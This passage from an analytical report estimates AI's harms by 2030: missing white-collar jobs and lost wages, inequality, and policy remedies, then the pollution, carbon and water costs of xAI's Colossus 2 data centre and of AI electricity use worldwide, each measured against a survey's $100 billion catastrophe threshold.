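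Frank and colleagues found in more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles that graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT was released. AI therefore probably did not start the decline. It is a more plausible cause of the recent part, because the payroll gap kept widening after interest rates peaked.

The French results raise doubts about the focus on young people, because vacancies were down by similar amounts for jobs requiring less than one year's experience (14%) and more than four years' (16%). A company can stop advertising senior jobs without reducing its senior staff, so vacancies may change before employment does. If they do, employment among experienced workers could fall later.

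### Inequality among people who have jobs

AI could increase inequality even if nearly everyone remains employed, by holding down wages, shifting income from workers to owners, or enriching some countries more than others.

The evidence on wages is weak. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds slower pay growth in occupations exposed to AI, but about three-fifths of the difference was already there between 2015 and 2019. The payroll study found that base pay had changed little, though its data exclude bonuses and shares. Across the US economy, pay rose 3% in the year to November 2026, less than prices did. According to Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence*, Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics speculated that AI was partly responsible, because pay had diverged between goods and service industries.

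Labour's share of income is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of companies, land and other property. In the United States it fell by about 5 percentage points between the mid-1970s and the 2010s, according to research cited by the FII Institute (2026). Generative AI came too late to have caused that decline, but AI could add to it if companies spend money on software instead of salaries. Each further percentage point of decline would move more than $200 billion a year from workers to owners, even if nobody lost a job.

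Those owners are a small group. Anthropic's founders, for example, held a stake worth about $200 billion when the company went public. Pension funds spread some of the gains from AI shares more widely, but wealthy households own most of the shares that American households hold.

AI sometimes narrows differences between workers in the same job. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study in which an AI assistant helped new and less skilled customer-support workers much more than experienced ones, apparently by passing on the best workers' methods. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings.

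These gains are compatible with the fall in hiring. AI may help employed beginners catch up with their senior colleagues, but an employer that gets more work from each beginner may also need fewer of them. Studies of employed workers leave out the people who weren't hired. The effect also depends on the skill. Bengio and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance writers and translators fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programmers rose 24%.

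Countries whose jobs are more exposed to AI also, to some extent, benefit more from it. Fortune (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect more than 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Poorer countries have fewer office jobs and so less to lose at first, but they own little of the technology, and those that sell call-centre work to rich countries could lose an important export. According to Goldman Sachs, employment in American call centres has fallen 39% relative to the overall labour market.

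### What the missing jobs cost

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the average annual wage across all occupations at $67,920 in May 2024. White-collar work includes both well-paid managers and low-paid clerks, so this is only a rough price for a missing job:

1.5 million × $67,920 = $102 billion a year

That is just over the survey's catastrophic threshold of $100 billion. If the gap stayed the same for five years, it would total $509 billion.

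Two corrections could make the loss much smaller. AI may have caused only part of the gap, and most of the people who weren't hired for office jobs are probably working elsewhere. Someone who earns $54,336 instead of $67,920 has lost a fifth of their pay. The table combines both corrections over five years.

| Share of the gap due to AI | All pay lost | Half of pay lost | A fifth of pay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
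| 100% | $509 billion | $255 billion | $102 billion |
| 50% | $255 billion | $127 billion | $51 billion |
| 20% | $102 billion | $51 billion | $20 billion |
| 8% | $41 billion | $20 billion | $8 billion |

The 50% and 8% come from a rough calculation with the payroll results. If a tenth of the 31.9 million white-collar workers are aged 22 to 25, a 19% shortfall in that group would be about 750,000 jobs, or half of the gap. The shortfall in the national survey was only a sixth as large, which would reduce the figure to 125,000 jobs, or 8% of the gap. Both figures assume that AI caused the whole shortfall among young workers and none among older ones. They also overstate the cost somewhat, because young people earn less than average.

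If AI caused half of the gap, the loss exceeds the $100 billion threshold as long as people lose at least 40% of their pay. If AI caused 8% of it, the loss stays below the threshold even if they lose all of their pay. Existing evidence doesn't show which share is closer to the truth. The United States may be on course for a catastrophe by the survey's definition even though its unemployment rate is 4%.

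In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, as Humlum and Vestergaard note. In a US labour force of about 170 million, a rise from 4% to 10% would put another 10 million people out of work. At the average wage, they would together lose $100 billion in wages in less than two months. No such rise appears in the 2026 data, but Amodei's forecast period runs until 2030.

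### Lost wages in a growing economy

A blackout that costs $100 billion destroys output, but when a company uses AI instead of hiring someone, the work still gets done. The salary it saves becomes profit, lower prices, or payments to its AI supplier. If the person it did not hire does useful work elsewhere, total income rises.

For this reason, many economists would subtract the gains from the $100 billion in lost wages to estimate the loss to society. The survey's scale leaves out those gains, and if they were counted, the missing jobs might not be a net loss.

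A net economic gain can still leave many people in hardship. The winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but nothing requires them to. A dollar also matters more to someone who has trouble paying rent than to someone with a large share portfolio. And people who miss out on a first office job lose both a year's pay and the experience that would have qualified them for the next one.

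Several million people in that position would be a serious social failure even in a richer country, and their loss of leverage could weaken their political influence. A government could reverse much of this harm by redistributing income, which makes it very different from an epidemic that kills a million people. The severity therefore depends more on how long people go without decent work and what support they get than on total lost wages.

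### What retraining, insurance and transfers can do

Retraining is the most popular remedy. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million for education and training and is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, some of the companies whose products may be causing the loss of white-collar jobs.

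The need is much larger than that budget. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation over the next decade. The $500 million would give each of them about $45. Only one in seven could move with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of jobs, so many of the workers who would have to pay for training are those least able to afford it.

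Randomised trials of retraining have had mixed results. In a large evaluation for the US Labor Department, giving job seekers access to training money did not measurably raise their earnings within 30 months. In several other trials, programmes that select applicants carefully and train them for particular local industries produced lasting earnings gains of more than 10%. Those programmes are small, though, and may work partly because they are selective. Courses also cannot fully replace a first job. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee argues that training policy undervalues what people learn at work, and that AI can remove the learning from a junior job even when the job still exists.

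Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay. A US programme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade covered half of the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. Economists compared people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme appears to have paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefit payments. But wage insurance is based on a previous wage, so it would not help a graduate who has never had an office job.

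Cash transfers can reach such people. The nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The larger payments supported people's incomes, and recipients worked only a little over an hour less per week than the comparison group, but they did not end up in noticeably better jobs. Paying $1,000 a month to 1.5 million people would cost $18 billion a year. Since nobody knows who the missing workers are, a government might have to pay a much larger group, and paying every American adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year.

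Taxes could raise some of the money and change employers' incentives. An American employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or about $5,200 on the average salary, and no such tax on an AI subscription. Removing that difference would help where AI and a worker cost about the same, but it would hardly affect a decision where AI costs a tenth as much. A tax on AI could raise more, though it would discourage uses that help workers. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to spend revenue from AI-driven productivity on jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. That would give people work as well as income, if governments could create the jobs quickly enough.

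The limits of these policies make the panel's 11% easier to understand, although the panel did not explain it in those terms. A company can hire fewer graduates without breaking a rule or misusing a model. Most existing support starts when someone loses a job, so it misses people who never got one. The survey's scale also counts lost wages even if a government replaces them in full, so transfers could greatly reduce hardship without changing the financial estimate. Political support may be the biggest constraint in the years to 2030. Congress let the trade programme that offered wage insurance lapse in July 2022, despite the good results.

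## Environmental harm: the Colossus 2 data centre and the global totals

Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Yet Saeri and colleagues' panel gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of leading to a catastrophe even with mitigation, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. Only 34 experts rated this area. On the survey's scale, an ecological catastrophe means the devastation of a continent, which AI is very unlikely to cause by 2030. AI is much closer to the $100 billion threshold, if future climate damage counts towards it.

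### A power plant on trailers

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that Colossus 2's computing hardware can draw about 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Among the data centres Epoch AI tracks, only Amazon and Anthropic's data centre at New Carlisle is larger. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

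The local grid could not supply that much power soon enough, so xAI brought gas turbines on trailers to Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the company said in January 2026 it was running 27 turbines. State regulators counted 46 in May and 69 by July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Neighbours describe a constant drone, like a plane taking off and never leaving.

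An energy-data firm that Gaffney cites estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At 946 megawatts that is about $10 billion a year, so each month spent waiting for the grid would have cost nearly $900 million. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at Colossus 2 and an older Memphis site, Colossus 1.

### The permit dispute

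In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated in January 2026 that such machines do need permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

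The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. It also filed a claim against the NAACP, as Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

The court refused to let the department end the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 30 October the court also refused xAI's request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources". The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not shut down the turbines. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that in early November the court had still not decided whether to order immediate changes at the site.

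Mississippi has given xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines with much better pollution controls. The company said in August that these would replace the unpermitted ones, a change that could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. State deadlines for removing most of the dirtier turbines fall between March and July 2027, by which time turbines described as temporary will have been on the site for nearly two years.

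### Air pollution around the site

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of one of these gases, nitrogen dioxide, from two satellites. Between April and July 2026, its level within 5 km of the turbines rose by about half relative to the surrounding area. This was the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the United States since 2020. The increase grew as more turbines arrived and was strongest in light winds, as expected from a local source.

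About 116,000 people live in the most affected area, and 76% of them are Black. Two-thirds of the residents live in Tennessee, whose regulators did not authorise the turbines. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that was recently active is 25 km away.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that fine particles from the turbines' emissions cause 4.4 premature deaths a year, and they value these deaths at $49 million. Using a different study of how particles affect death rates would nearly double the estimated number of deaths. The estimate leaves out smog, childhood asthma and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

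It also depends on how much the turbines emit. Qiang and colleagues calculated emissions from the turbine models and their running time. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated them from satellite images of the plume and got a figure four times as high. The figures for deaths and damage in the last column are based on the assumption that both rise in proportion to emissions.

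| | Calculated from turbine models | Estimated from satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides per hour | 216 kg | 870 kg |
| Multiple of the permanent plant's limit (47 kg) | 4.6 | 19 |
| Premature deaths per year | 4.4 | about 18 |
| Health damage per year | $49 million | about $200 million |

The lower figure fits the amount of gas delivered to the site, which implies 181 to 309 kg an hour in late summer. To emit 870 kg, the turbines without the best controls would have to run constantly at full power and emit about twice as much per unit of electricity as Qiang and colleagues assume. But Gauld and colleagues calibrated their method against seven power plants that measure their own emissions. Both estimates are far above what the permanent plant may emit.

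Most of this harm is avoidable. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) passes turbine exhaust over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Only 14 of the 69 turbines had SCR in July, and fitting it to the rest would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

A regulator who considers only one turbine's stay at one site has little reason to require SCR. On a new turbine, each dollar spent on SCR brings about 18 cents of health benefits in the first year, but $1.49 to $1.62 over 30 years. More than 80% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, so if the state counted only benefits to its own residents, SCR would not be worth its cost even over 30 years. Qiang and colleagues therefore want emission standards that apply to a turbine wherever it goes. The White House began reviewing a proposed federal rule for mobile turbines in October.

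The local harm is serious for Memphis and Southaven but tiny on the survey's scale. Even at 18 deaths a year each, about 11,000 such power plants would have to run for five years to kill a million people.

### The carbon cost of one data centre

Carbon dioxide (CO2) spreads around the world, so its damage does not depend on who lives near the turbines. Economists price this damage with the social cost of carbon, an estimate in today's money of all the future harm from one extra tonne. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) uses about $190 a tonne, a US government estimate from 2023, and also tests an older value of about $50.

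If Colossus 2's computing hardware ran at full load all year:

electricity = 946 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 8.3 terawatt-hours (TWh)

emissions = 8.3 million megawatt-hours × 0.4 tonnes = 3.3 million tonnes of CO2

damage = 3.3 million tonnes × $190 = $0.63 billion a year

The figure of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour is close to the average of 0.42 that Muller's figures imply for American data centres, but it may be too low for this site. According to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, the 41 permanent turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. For a plant of about 1,240 megawatts, that is roughly 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The calculation also omits cooling and other equipment, which can add as much as about 40% to the computers' power draw.

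| Assumptions | Emissions per year | Damage at $190 a tonne | Damage at $50 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only, 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour | 3.3 million tonnes | $0.63 billion | $0.17 billion |
| With cooling, 0.4 tonnes | 4.6 million tonnes | $0.88 billion | $0.23 billion |
| With cooling, 0.5 tonnes | 5.8 million tonnes | $1.10 billion | $0.29 billion |

These figures are on the high side, because a real data centre does not run at full load all the time. The climate damage is probably several times the local health damage, but it is much harder to notice because it falls on people all over the world, mostly decades from now.

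### AI's share of electricity, carbon and water

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The agency's December outlook raises the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh and attributes about 75% of the increase to AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

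AI's current electricity use is less clear, since many data centres also store files and run websites. Muller relies on an earlier figure of 15% of data-centre energy, which would be 73 TWh worldwide in 2025. The IEA's projections imply more. If AI accounts for three-quarters of an increase of roughly 500 TWh, it adds 375 TWh by 2030. The agency also expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple over the period, which implies a starting level of about 188 TWh. This estimate is rough because it combines two IEA publications and because AI-focused data centres also do some other work.

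Alex de Vries-Gao estimated in the journal *Patterns* in 2025 that AI systems cause 33 to 80 million tonnes of CO2 emissions a year. The world's energy system emits about 38 billion tonnes, so AI's share is 0.1% to 0.2%. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the IEA expects emissions from all data centres to rise 70% by 2030. That is less than the expected growth in their electricity use, because some of the new supply will be clean.

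De Vries-Gao estimated that AI used 313 to 765 billion litres of water in 2025, including water used by power stations. The IEA estimates that all data centres use about 560 billion litres a year. The two estimates are based on different assumptions about power stations, and few companies publish enough data to show which is more accurate. Even 765 billion litres is about 0.02% of the fresh water that people withdraw each year.

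Water is therefore mainly a local problem. The Memphis utility expected Colossus 1 to need a million gallons a day at full capacity, according to Michigan Public (2024). xAI promised to build a plant that would supply recycled water instead, but the city never secured a binding agreement and the company paused construction. A local water group says finishing the plant would cost another $100 million. That is less than three days of Anthropic's payments, according to Gaffney, or about two and a half days at $1.25 billion a month.

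### What $100 billion of climate damage would take

AI would have to emit 526 million tonnes of CO2 to cause $100 billion of damage at $190 a tonne, or 2 billion tonnes at $50 a tonne. On the simplest of the calculations above, about 32 data centres the size of Colossus 2 would emit 526 million tonnes in five years.

The table estimates AI's total emissions from 2026 to 2030, assuming that its electricity use triples at a steady rate and its electricity stays as carbon-intensive as it is now. The five-year total would then be about ten times AI's 2025 emissions.

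| Starting estimate for AI in 2025 | Emissions, 2026 to 2030 | Damage at $190 a tonne | Damage at $50 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 TWh | 295 million tonnes | $56 billion | $15 billion |
| 188 TWh | 760 million tonnes | $144 billion | $38 billion |
| 33 to 80 million tonnes of CO2 | 335 to 810 million tonnes | $64 to $154 billion | $17 to $41 billion |

If electricity becomes cleaner at the rate the IEA expects, these totals fall by about a tenth. The electricity-based estimates exclude emissions from making chips and buildings. So AI may well cause more than $100 billion of climate damage by 2030 at the higher price, but the damage is well below that at the lower price.

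The survey question covers harm that occurs between 2025 and 2030, though, and most of the damage from a tonne emitted in 2028 will come much later. A strict reading excludes that later damage, which leaves mostly air pollution. Muller puts the health damage from powering all American data centres at $4.6 billion a year. With the same growth path and the two electricity estimates, AI's share would total roughly $7 billion to $18 billion over five years. Other countries, especially China with its coal plants, would add more, but probably not enough to be sure of reaching $100 billion.

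Deaths would not reach the threshold under either interpretation. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that about 4,400 tonnes of CO2 cause one extra death by 2100. At that rate, 760 million tonnes would cause about 170,000 deaths, nearly all after 2030.

### Is 12% too high?

Growth in electricity use partly supports the panel's rating. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while the world's total demand rose 3% (Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). Much of the new supply will come from fossil fuels. The IEA expects that by 2030 gas will provide about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal about half in China.

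Power plants also keep running after the boom that funded them ends. According to a count cited by Qiang and colleagues, the planned capacity of gas plants that would supply American data centres directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts. Developers will not build all of that, but a quarter of it, running at half capacity, would emit about 83 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or 2.5 billion tonnes over 30 years. Companies are making the decisions now, but most of those emissions would come after the period the survey covers.

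An expert might also reason that climate change is already doing enormous damage and that AI makes it worse. If each tonne of emissions does $190 of damage, AI would reach the threshold by causing only 0.3% of the world's energy emissions over five years. Someone who did not separate AI's contribution from the rest could even treat the catastrophe as already under way.

The counterargument is that AI makes very little difference to the global climate. Under the standard relationship between emissions and temperature, 760 million tonnes of CO2 would warm the planet by about 0.0003 °C, too little to have a noticeable effect on any continent. AI also brings economic benefits, which the survey's scale does not subtract from the harm. Muller calculates that if AI raised American output by just 0.5%, the pollution damage from its electricity would equal 2.4% of the gain.

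AI could also reduce emissions, for example by making factories, buildings and power grids more efficient. The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing applications could save about 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2035. On the higher electricity estimate, AI itself would emit about 225 million tonnes in 2030, so achieving about a sixth of the potential savings would offset its emissions. But the savings depend on many companies changing how they work, while the emissions begin as soon as a data centre opens. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes the gap so far between AI's energy use and its use to cut emissions. AI could also add to emissions by helping oil and gas companies extract fuel more cheaply.

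The 12% average looks much too high as the chance of ecological devastation by 2030, but too low as the chance that AI's emissions in those years will eventually cost the world $100 billion. It may well combine answers from many experts who were thinking of devastation with answers from a few who were thinking of the eventual cost.

### Why efficiency has not reduced demand

Computers are getting much better at doing AI work with less electricity. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes the improvement per task as faster than anything in the history of energy. The total still rose, because:

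total electricity = number of tasks × electricity per task

If electricity per task had halved in 2025, for example, the number of tasks would have had to triple to produce the 50% increase in electricity use at AI-focused data centres. More people are using AI, and newer uses such as agents can need far more computing than a short chatbot answer.

Efficiency may encourage some of this growth by making each task cheaper. It is hard to say how much, because models also became more useful over the same period. But where electricity is scarce, as in Memphis, a company that installs more efficient chips will probably keep using all the power it can get and do more work with it.

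Shortages are a stronger limit for now. The IEA expects a lack of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment to slow construction for years. Data centres already planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply. These shortages hold down emissions, but the lack of grid capacity also pushes companies towards using their own gas turbines.

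### Cleaner power, better sites and reporting rules

The damage from a data centre's electricity use depends on its location. Muller estimates the climate and health damage from each megawatt-hour that data centres use at $66 in Oregon and $148 in Tennessee, where the power plants are dirtier. At 8.3 TWh a year, the annual damage would be about $0.55 billion in Oregon and $1.2 billion in Tennessee. Choosing Oregon may prevent less damage than this difference suggests, because the estimates are averages. If Oregon's clean plants already run as much as they can, a new data centre there may lead a gas plant somewhere else to burn more fuel.

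New clean power avoids that problem if it would not have been built without the data centre. According to a 2025 study in *Nature Sustainability*, the best available practices for efficiency, location and cleaner electricity could cut the carbon emissions of American AI servers by up to 73% and their water use by up to 86%, though the existing energy system limits how far companies can go. The IEA expects renewables to supply nearly 70% of data centres' electricity in the European Union by 2030.

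A carbon price would give companies a reason to choose cleaner power. At $190 a tonne, electricity that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour would cost $76 more per megawatt-hour, over half the average American commercial price. But for Colossus 2, the total charge would be only about 6% of the revenue that a data centre of its size can earn. The carbon price would probably affect where the company gets its power more than how much computing it builds.

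In March the White House asked AI companies to sign a voluntary pledge to "build, bring, or buy" their own electricity, so that households would not pay for it through higher bills. xAI signed it. The pledge may protect households, but it does not require the power to be clean, and on-site gas is often the quickest way to meet it.

Some governments have paused construction. New York ordered the first statewide pause on large new data centres in July, while Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure. A pause protects the people who would have lived near the data centres, but it does less for the climate if the developer builds in another state with a dirtier grid.

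Reporting rules are cheaper and would help with all of this. The European Union already requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use. The operator of the Southaven turbines does not publicly report their hourly emissions, and researchers needed satellites to measure how much the air had changed. Better data would not reduce emissions on their own, but they would let regulators check compliance with permits and let a city see whether a promised water plant made any difference.

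Time limits what any of these measures can do by 2030. If AI's electricity were half as carbon-intensive from 2026 onwards, the higher estimate of climate damage would fall from $144 billion to $72 billion, below the threshold. But companies have already ordered many of the turbines they will use over that period, and new transmission lines and nuclear plants usually take longer than that to build. This may be why the panel expected mitigation to lower the chance of a catastrophe only from 17% to 12%. Exhaust filters can be installed much sooner, so people in Memphis could have cleaner air long before AI's effect on the climate shrinks.
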